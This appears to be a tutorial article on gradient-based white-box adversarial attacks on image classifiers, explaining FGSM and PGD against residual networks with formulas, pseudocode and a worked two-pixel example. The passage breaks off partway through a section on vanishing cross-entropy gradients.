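# Gradient-based white-box attacks and the vulnerability of residual networks

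## Image classifiers, residual networks and the white-box attacker

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Because the model is a differentiable function, an attacker who has a copy of it can use calculus, rather than guess, to find which way to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Researchers call this a gradient-based white-box attack.

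Residual networks, a 2015 design for very deep image classifiers, are a common target of gradient-based white-box attacks, and they fail badly without special training. It is less clear how much of this failure comes from the residual design and how much from properties that all image classifiers share.

### The classifier and its two gradients

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 3,072 values, and after division by 255 each lies between 0 and 1. A classifier takes this list, the vector $x$, and returns one score for each of $k$ classes. These scores $z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x)$ are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

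$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{z_i(x)}}$$

The error in a prediction is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the true class. The loss is about 0.01 when the true class gets probability 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gets 0.01. Standard training lowers the average loss over many labelled pictures by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$.

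Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, applies the chain rule from the output backwards. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is $p_j - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for every other class. At each layer it then computes the derivative with respect to that layer's weights, which training uses, and the derivative with respect to that layer's input, which it needs to continue to the layer below. The lowest layer's input is the image itself, and training does not use the derivative with respect to it. An attacker uses that derivative to change the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. This takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

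Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote this out for a small network (the paper dates from 2013; 2017 is the year of the preprint). The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units with outputs $\delta_k$ and a single output $g$ between 0 and 1, and all units use the S-shaped sigmoid function. With $v_{ki}$ for the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$, and $w_k$ for the weight from that unit to the output, the derivative is

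$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Every term on the right-hand side is either a weight or a value the network has already computed to make its prediction. The factor $g(1-g)$ is almost 0 when $g$ is close to 0 or 1, so a very confident network can have a nearly useless gradient. This caused problems in the first experiments, described below.

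Most of the research uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that "ImageNet" can mean either a collection of 14 million images in 21,841 categories or the subset used in a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Robustness researchers normally mean the subset. The competition's organisers never released the test labels, so published accuracies refer to the validation images.

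### Residual blocks and how they got their shape

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that adding layers to a network can make it worse even on its own training data. The paper compared "plain" networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, trained on ImageNet. The 18-layer network had an error of 27.94% on the validation images, and the 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%. The deeper network also had a higher training error throughout, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. This is surprising because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its trained layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. The training algorithm did not find that solution or another as good.

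Their remedy was to make "pass the input through unchanged" easy to learn. A residual block computes

$$\text{output} = x + F(x)$$

where $x$ is now the input of the block and $F$ is a short stack of ordinary layers. If the best thing for a block to do is nothing, training only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero. The path that carries $x$ to the addition is the skip connection. With skip connections the 18-layer error barely moved (27.88%), while the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. In this comparison the skip connections added no weights at all, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain.

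$F$ usually contains two convolutions, each with batch normalisation and a ReLU. A convolution produces many output channels, each by computing the same weighted sum at every position of the picture, typically over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After training, the network normally uses stored means and deviations, so batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. It can therefore enlarge or shrink an attacker's gradient, but it does not block it.

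A few months later the same group changed the order of these parts. In the original block each convolution came first and a ReLU followed the addition; in the "pre-activation" block of He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, batch normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution and nothing follows the addition. On CIFAR-10 the error of a 110-layer network went from 6.61% to 6.37%. The algebra also becomes very simple. If $x_l$ is the input of block $l$, then for any deeper block $D$

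$$x_D = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{D-1} F_i(x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_D}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{D-1} F_i(x_i)\right)$$

The "1" comes from the skip path, which carries part of the gradient at a late block to an early block without passing it through any weights. This holds exactly only while the skip path is a pure copy, which it is not in the few blocks that change the size of the data (two in the CIFAR-10 networks). He and colleagues cared about this because it eases training, but the equation applies equally to an attacker's gradient, which must reach the first block, one convolution above the pixels. The equation alone does not establish that skip connections make a network easier to attack, because a gradient can pass through them unchanged and still be small or point towards no nearby error.

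Many robustness experiments use a wider variant. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, argued that the original networks were too thin and too deep, and multiplied the number of channels by a factor $k$. Their CIFAR-10 network starts with a 16-channel convolution, followed by three groups of $N$ blocks with $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels. The name WideResNet-$d$-$k$ (or WRN-$d$-$k$) gives the depth and this factor. With two convolutions per block, the depth is $d = 6N + 4$ (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), so a depth of 28 means four blocks per group and 34 means five. WideResNet-28-10 has 160, 320 and 640 channels in its three groups and 36.5 million weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured its error on unmodified CIFAR-10 images as 4.17%.

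### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

The usual definition of an adversarial example has changed little in a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$ made from a real input $x$ by a well-crafted change that keeps $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ very small and is meant to cause a wrong output. Its example is a picture of a panda. Making this definition measurable requires specifying the attacker. Biggio and colleagues did this by describing the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability, and a statement of all three is now called a threat model.

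A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence. Weaker attackers may see only the model's output scores, or only its predicted label. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) also lists attackers who train their own substitute model, run a gradient attack on it, and hope the result works on the target.

Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that the white-box attacker is realistic. They argue that companies keep their weights secret, and that an intruder with access to both the weights and the stream of images could simply alter the prediction. This seems right for most commercial services, but it does not apply to models whose weights are public. Secrecy can also offer little protection. When Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker only 100 samples to train a substitute model, attacks on their malware detectors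 succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge, though copying a very large model would take far more data. Even where the white-box attacker is unrealistic, studying the white-box case is useful because it measures how well the classifier itself resists attack, without the help of secrecy.

An untargeted attacker wants the classifier to predict any wrong class, and a targeted attacker wants it to predict a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls these goals "error-generic" and "error-specific". An untargeted attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ large for the true class $y$, while a targeted attacker looks for one that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ small for the chosen class $t$.

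Capability comes down to a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. Usually $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ whose size is at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and which keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An attack's budget limits how much it may change an image, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. A common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 3% of the full range. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change at once. If the values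 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 norm of 1, but it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of almost 32.

Neither norm matches human vision well. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a ball that moves slightly between two frames of a film. The ℓ2 distance between the frames is large, though the scene has barely changed.

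### The discovery in 2013

Two groups published gradient attacks on neural networks in the same year. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, where the attacker is a spammer or a malware author. Their algorithm steps against the gradient of the detector's "malicious" score and projects the sample back whenever it moves beyond the permitted distance from the original. They tested it on malicious-PDF detectors that count keywords, with an attacker who could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

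The neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the attack's search stopped after a few steps. Far from the decision boundary, their output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, many more files got past the same networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They fixed a target class $l$ and looked for the smallest change that produces it:

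$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted class and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for class $l$, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. They made AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classify randomly chosen images as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel's range.

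On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and the gradient supplies that direction. Between 2% and 87% of the adversarial examples, depending on the pair of models, also fooled a network they had not been made for.

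None of these networks had skip connections, which appeared in this form two years later. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, have the same weakness. Residual blocks therefore cannot be the origin of adversarial examples, though they may make networks more or less vulnerable to them.

### Robust accuracy and the min-max problem

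Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and its true value refers to the worst change in the allowed set. Write $M(x)$ for the margin, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, which is negative when the model errs. For $n$ test images the true robust accuracy is

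$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} M(x_i + \delta) > 0 \,\right\}$$

where # counts the images that meet the condition. One successful $\delta$ settles the matter for an image. A failed search settles nothing, since a better search might have succeeded, as it did with the PDF files. Any particular attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The same worst case can go into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as

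$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the allowed change that does most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose weights for which even that damage is small. Adversarial training alternates between the two, making fresh adversarial examples against the current weights and then updating the weights on them. If the inner maximum at some image stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the set, and no allowed change can cause an error there. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. In practice training relies on an approximation, either a single gradient step (the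 fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or many small ones (projected gradient descent, PGD), and whatever the approximation misses, training misses too.

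## How a projected gradient attack works, step by step

The inner maximum of the min-max problem has no formula for a deep network, but it has one for a linear function, and the loss is nearly linear very close to the image. A gradient attack therefore maximizes this linear approximation and uses the solution as a step.

### The best step when the loss is linear

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$,

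$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta, \qquad g^\top\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can influence only the sum. Under an ℓ∞ budget each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\varepsilon$:

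$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The step does not depend on the size of $g_i$. A pixel that hardly affects the loss changes as much as the most influential one, because changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change.

Under an ℓ2 budget all pixels share one allowance, and it pays to spend it where the gradient is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

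$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Both results are cases of a lemma in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), which uses Hölder's inequality to find the best change to the input of a linear function for any ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is at the opposite extreme from ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, the best step puts the whole budget on the single pixel with the largest $|g_i|$.

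An attack under an ℓ∞ budget can raise the loss substantially even when every pixel changes very little. If the gradient has $n$ entries of average size $m$, the sign step raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made this argument for the output of a linear model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the gain is about $96m$. Random noise is a poor attack because a step of the same size with random signs changes the linearised loss by zero on average and, if all gradient entries have size $m$, typically deviates from zero by only about $1.7m$, some 55 times less than the sign step's gain.

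Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, give the error of the linear approximation as order $\varepsilon^2$. So where the loss is smooth, halving the budget halves the gain and cuts the error to about a quarter. They also compared seven attacks on three CIFAR networks, two of them residual. Repeated sign steps were the most effective attack for distances measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and repeated normalised-gradient steps were the most effective in the ℓ2 norm. This ranking held for every model and defence they tried, which supports the usual practice of matching the step to the norm of the budget.

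### One full step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method takes the ℓ∞ solution literally and moves the whole distance at once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A single gradient step requires one run of backpropagation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the version with the normalised gradient as "Fast Gradient L2".

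For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case. The model passes $w^\top x + b$ through a sigmoid, so the loss for a given class always rises in the same direction, however far the input moves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified digits and 99% after an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

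A deep network with ReLUs is piecewise linear. As the input moves, ReLUs switch on or off, and the gradient changes abruptly at each switch. If an attacker takes one long step, the gradient may no longer be accurate by the end of it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where these switches occur along a line through the input. The FGSM direction crossed significantly more linear pieces than a random direction, so FGSM's linear approximation is worse along the line it uses. The paper concludes that this falsifies the claim that adversarial examples come from networks being too linear. That may be too strong, since a function can change slope often and still increase a lot, but the finding does explain why one gradient is seldom enough.

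Giving FGSM a larger budget also shows the limits of a single step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier without skip connections, on all 50,000 validation images. With a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, FGSM roughly halved the accuracy, and raising the budget to 32 made almost no further difference. An ideal attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget, because it allows every change that the smaller one does. FGSM cannot fall back on a smaller change. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out that it always moves by the fixed amount $\varepsilon$ and so leaves most of the allowed set unexplored.

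### Many small steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

The obvious repair is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point and continue. This is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. Starting from $x_0 = x$, it repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping works on each pixel value separately. With $x'$ for the proposed new value of a pixel and $x$ for the original, it returns

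$$\min\big\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\big\}$$

which keeps the value both within $\varepsilon$ of the original and within the range of a valid image. They used $\alpha = 1$, one unit of the 0–255 scale per step, and $\min(\varepsilon+4,\, 1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, which makes 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb, as just enough to reach the edge of the allowed set at a bearable cost.

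Mądry and colleagues wrote the same update for a general set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Their printed formula has $x$ inside the gradient where they meant $x^t$. $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. They called the method projected gradient descent, a standard name in optimisation. Since the attacker wants to increase the loss, the method is actually gradient ascent, or descent on the negative loss. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that the name is still used despite this.

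The practical novelty of PGD was that Mądry and colleagues started each run at a random point in the allowed set instead of at the image itself. Without the random start, PGD under an ℓ∞ budget is exactly the basic iterative method, as Maini, Wong and Kolter note in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). Many papers use the two names interchangeably. With one step of size $\alpha = \varepsilon$ from the image itself, PGD reduces to FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

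Iteration makes the attack much stronger against residual networks with standard training. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that it had classified correctly, allowing an ℓ∞ change of 0.031, about 8/255. ResNet-56 still classified 23.0% of the images correctly under FGSM and ResNet-164 classified 29.0%, but both fell to 0.0% under PGD. BiT-M-R101x3, a much wider 101-layer residual network pretrained on a larger dataset, fell from 85.2% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD. Tests with FGSM alone would have made it look far more robust than the other two.

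### The algorithm written out

The pseudocode below is for an untargeted attack on one image with pixel values between 0 and 1. $M$ is the margin and $z$ is the current modified image.

```
Input: image x, true class y, budget ε, step size α,
       number of steps T, number of restarts R

 1  best ← x;  lowest ← M(x)
 2  repeat R times:
 3      z ← clip(x + random_start(), 0, 1)
 4      for t = 1, ..., T:
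 5          g ← gradient of L(θ, z, y) with respect to z
 6          z ← z + step(g)
 7          z ← x + project(z − x)
 8          z ← clip(z, 0, 1)
 9          if M(z) < lowest:  best ← z;  lowest ← M(z)
10  return best
```

Three of the operations depend on the norm:

| Operation | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| random_start() | each entry uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,\eta/\lVert\eta\rVert_2$, with $\eta$ drawn from a Gaussian |
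| step(g) | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\alpha\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| project(δ) | clip each entry to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ | $\varepsilon\,\delta/\max(\varepsilon, \lVert\delta\rVert_2)$ |

**Random start (line 3).** The ℓ∞ version starts at a random point anywhere in the allowed box. The ℓ2 version shown here starts at a random point on the surface of the ball. It comes from *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which attacks radio receivers.

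**Step (lines 5 and 6).** The attacker takes the sign of the gradient or divides it by its norm. Ordinary gradient ascent adds the raw gradient times a constant, but Maini and colleagues explain that the gradient near an unmodified image is usually too small for this to make progress. The gradient is small because of the softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the loss equals $-(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the margin, so it is a hundredth the size of the margin's gradient at a confidence of 0.99 and a millionth at 0.999999. Taking the sign or dividing by the norm cancels the factor $1-p_y$. The result is the best step for a linear loss, with $\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which Maini and colleagues call steepest descent. Neither method works if the gradient is exactly zero. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses a small positive constant to keep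 the ℓ2 calculation stable when the norm is close to zero.

**Projection (line 7).** Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a step has brought the total change in two pixels to $(0.09, 0.12)$. Under the ℓ∞ budget, only the second value is too large, and projection gives $(0.09, 0.10)$. Under the ℓ2 budget, the norm of the change is 0.15, so projection multiplies both values by two thirds, which gives $(0.06, 0.08)$. Projection acts on the total change since the original image, so the attack stays within the budget however many steps it takes. Projection doesn't alter a change that is already within the budget.

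**Clipping to valid pixels (line 8).** Clipping cannot undo the projection, because the original value of each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so moving an invalid value back to 0 or 1 also moves it closer to the original. Under an ℓ∞ budget, lines 7 and 8 both limit each value separately, and together they do the same as the clipping formula of Kurakin and colleagues. In the ℓ1 attack, the best step changes a single pixel. If that pixel is already at 0 or 1, the attack can select it again at every step without making progress. Maini and colleagues prevent this by selecting only among pixels that can still move.

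**Keeping the best point (line 9).** Shorter versions of PGD omit this line and return the point from the last step, as the pseudocode in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* does. But the margin does not fall at every step, so an earlier point may be better, and the threat model lets the attacker submit any allowed image. Recording the best point adds almost no computation, because computing the next gradient already requires running the network on $z$.

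**Restarts (line 2).** The attack would give the same result every time from a fixed start. Different random starts can lead to different local maxima of the loss, and one success is enough. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an adversarially trained MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Its accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40 steps and 91.8% against one run of 100 steps. Taking the best of 20 runs lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%, respectively. The network's true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 89.3%.

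They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values were similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. In the same paper, an attack that doesn't use gradients found many errors in the MNIST network under an ℓ2 budget where PGD had found few.

The step size and the number of steps must fit the budget $\varepsilon$. In one set of tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size $2.5\,\varepsilon/100$, for a total of $2.5\,\varepsilon$. This is enough to cross the allowed set, which is $2\varepsilon$ wide, and then move along its edge. Their attack for training on CIFAR-10 took 7 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Those steps total 14/255, so a pixel that starts at one end of its 16/255 range cannot quite reach the other. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*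 (2026) uses steps of $0.25\,\varepsilon$ from a single random start, but it aims to follow one run closely rather than find the worst case. Some later versions of the attack shorten the step during the run.

A targeted attack needs few changes. The attacker now wants the loss for a chosen class $t$ to fall, so the class in line 5 becomes $t$ and the sign in line 6 becomes minus:

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(\theta, z, t)\big)$$

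*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) covers both targeted and untargeted attacks with one formula containing "±". For a targeted attack, line 9 must also change, because success means that class $t$ has the largest logit. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, since lowering the loss for one class raises it for the other.

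An untargeted attack on ImageNet often makes a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which is a minor error. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which might make it classify a dog as an aeroplane. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the iterated version of this attack makes the model err on more than 99% of images, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM.

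### A residual block attacked by hand

An example with two pixels is small enough to check on paper. The network is one residual block followed by a linear output:

$$h = x + \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}(1.4 - x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad M = h_1 + 0.2\,h_2 - 0.55$$

There are two classes, and $M$ is the margin of the true class over the other. The image has two pixels, $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the ℓ∞ budget is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so each pixel must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, which rises exactly when $M$ falls, so the attacker steps against the sign of the margin's gradient.

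The ReLU divides the plane into two pieces. Where $x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 1.4$ it outputs zero and the block simply copies its input. Elsewhere it is active, and substituting $h$ into $M$ gives a different linear function:

$$M = \begin{cases} x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 - 0.55, & \nabla M = (1,\; 0.2) \quad \text{(ReLU off)}\\[4pt] 0.5\,x_1 - 0.8\,x_2 + 0.15, & \nabla M = (0.5,\; -0.8) \quad \text{(ReLU on)} \end{cases}$$

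In the second case, the skip connection still contributes $(1, 0.2)$, and the branch adds $(-0.5, -1)$. Darkening the second pixel therefore raises the margin when the ReLU is on, although it lowers the margin slightly when the ReLU is off.

At the start, the ReLU receives $1.4 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.1$, so it is off. The margin is $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.55 = 0.05$, so the classification is correct. Because the ReLU is off, the gradient comes only through the skip connection. FGSM lowers both pixels by 0.1 and reaches $(0.4, 0.4)$. There the ReLU is on and outputs 0.2, so $h = (0.5, 0.4)$ and the margin is $0.5 + 0.08 - 0.55 = 0.03$. The attack fails because the margin is still positive, whereas the linear approximation gave $0.05 - 0.1 \times 1.2 = -0.07$.

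A shorter step in the same direction would fail too. If both pixels fall by $s$, the margin drops to 0.01 at $s = 0.033$, where the ReLU switches on, and then rises again. To cause an error, the attacker needs a different direction, which requires a second gradient.

PGD with step size 0.04, started at the image itself to keep the arithmetic simple, proceeds as follows:

| Step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Input to the ReLU | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
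|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.050 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.46, 0.46) | 0.02 | 0.012 | (0.5, −0.8) |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.50) | (0.42, 0.50) | −0.02 | −0.030 | (1, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.46) | (0.40, 0.46) | 0.08 | −0.018 | (0.5, −0.8) |
| 4 | (0.36, 0.50) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.00 | −0.050 | (1, 0.2) |
| 5 | (0.36, 0.46) | (0.40, 0.46) | 0.08 | −0.018 | (0.5, −0.8) |

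The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM but is short, ending at $(0.46, 0.46)$. The gradient there includes the branch, so the attack reverses the second pixel's direction and causes an error at step 2. Projection first has an effect at step 3, when the first pixel would fall to 0.38 and line 7 returns it to 0.40. After that, the first pixel stays at the edge of its range and only the second one moves.

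At step 4 the input to the ReLU is exactly zero, where its derivative does not exist. The table follows the usual software convention and sets the derivative to 0, as if the ReLU were off. The attack then lowers the second pixel again, returns to $(0.40, 0.46)$, and keeps alternating between the same two points. It cannot settle because the sign step has a fixed length. On the line $x_1 = 0.4$, the margin has a V-shaped minimum at $x_2 = 0.5$, and every step is 0.04 long, even from the minimum itself. With a step size of 0.02, the attack takes six steps instead of four to reach $(0.40, 0.50)$ and then alternates between margins of −0.05 and −0.034, a swing half as wide.

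In this small case we can prove that −0.05 is the true minimum. For any fixed $x_1$, the margin is lowest where the ReLU switches, at $x_2 = (1.4 - x_1)/2$, where it equals $0.9\,x_1 - 0.41$. The smallest allowed $x_1$ is 0.4, which gives −0.05. PGD hit this point exactly only because the numbers are convenient. From a random start it would normally jump back and forth across the minimum without landing on it.

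The alternation can change whether an image counts as robust. If the constant in the margin were 0.51 instead of 0.55, every margin would rise by 0.04 and every gradient would stay the same. PGD would therefore visit the same points, now with margins of 0.052, 0.010, 0.022, −0.010 and 0.022. A five-step attack that returns its last point would fail, and the image would count as robust. An attack that keeps the best point would return the misclassified point from step 4.

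The ℓ2 step does better than FGSM on the original example. The normalised gradient is about $(0.98, 0.20)$, and one step of length 0.1 against it reaches $(0.402, 0.480)$, where the margin is about −0.033. This point is also within the ℓ∞ budget, since neither pixel moved by more than 0.1. FGSM moved the second pixel as far as the first, although its gradient was only a fifth as large, and that movement switched the ReLU on too strongly. With thousands of pixels, the sign step usually does better, because an ℓ2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ then fills only a tiny part of the ℓ∞ box.

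## What makes a gradient attack strong or weak

In the two-pixel example, a short calculation proved that PGD had reached the lowest possible margin, but such a proof is impractical for a large network. Researchers therefore evaluate PGD by restarting it many times and comparing its results with those of attacks that search differently.

### A hundred thousand restarts

In the experiment described above, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were similar although the end points were far apart. The final losses were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones.

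The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points the loss dipped in the middle, so these were separate maxima and not one broad plateau. Even at its lowest, the loss on this line was well above that of a random point. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

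Madry et al. conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should also resist every "first-order adversary", their term for an attacker who uses only first derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They accepted that isolated higher maxima of the loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would rarely reach them.

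The experiment suggests that an unlucky starting point is probably not why an attack fails. It can't detect a flaw shared by all the runs, since they all used the same loss and the same kind of step. The paper's own MNIST network has such a problem under an ℓ2 budget, where PGD missed many errors that an attack using only the predicted labels found. PGD found hardly any errors even at a budget of 4.5, although changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. The derivative of a threshold is zero on both sides, which probably explains why PGD found so few.

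This doesn't strictly refute the conjecture, because the successful attack used no gradients, but it shows that a network can resist PGD without being robust. The original result has held up better on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the group's adversarially trained network with four different attacks and lowered its robust accuracy only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

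### How cross-entropy gradients vanish

The most damaging weakness of ordinary PGD lies in its loss. For any number of classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

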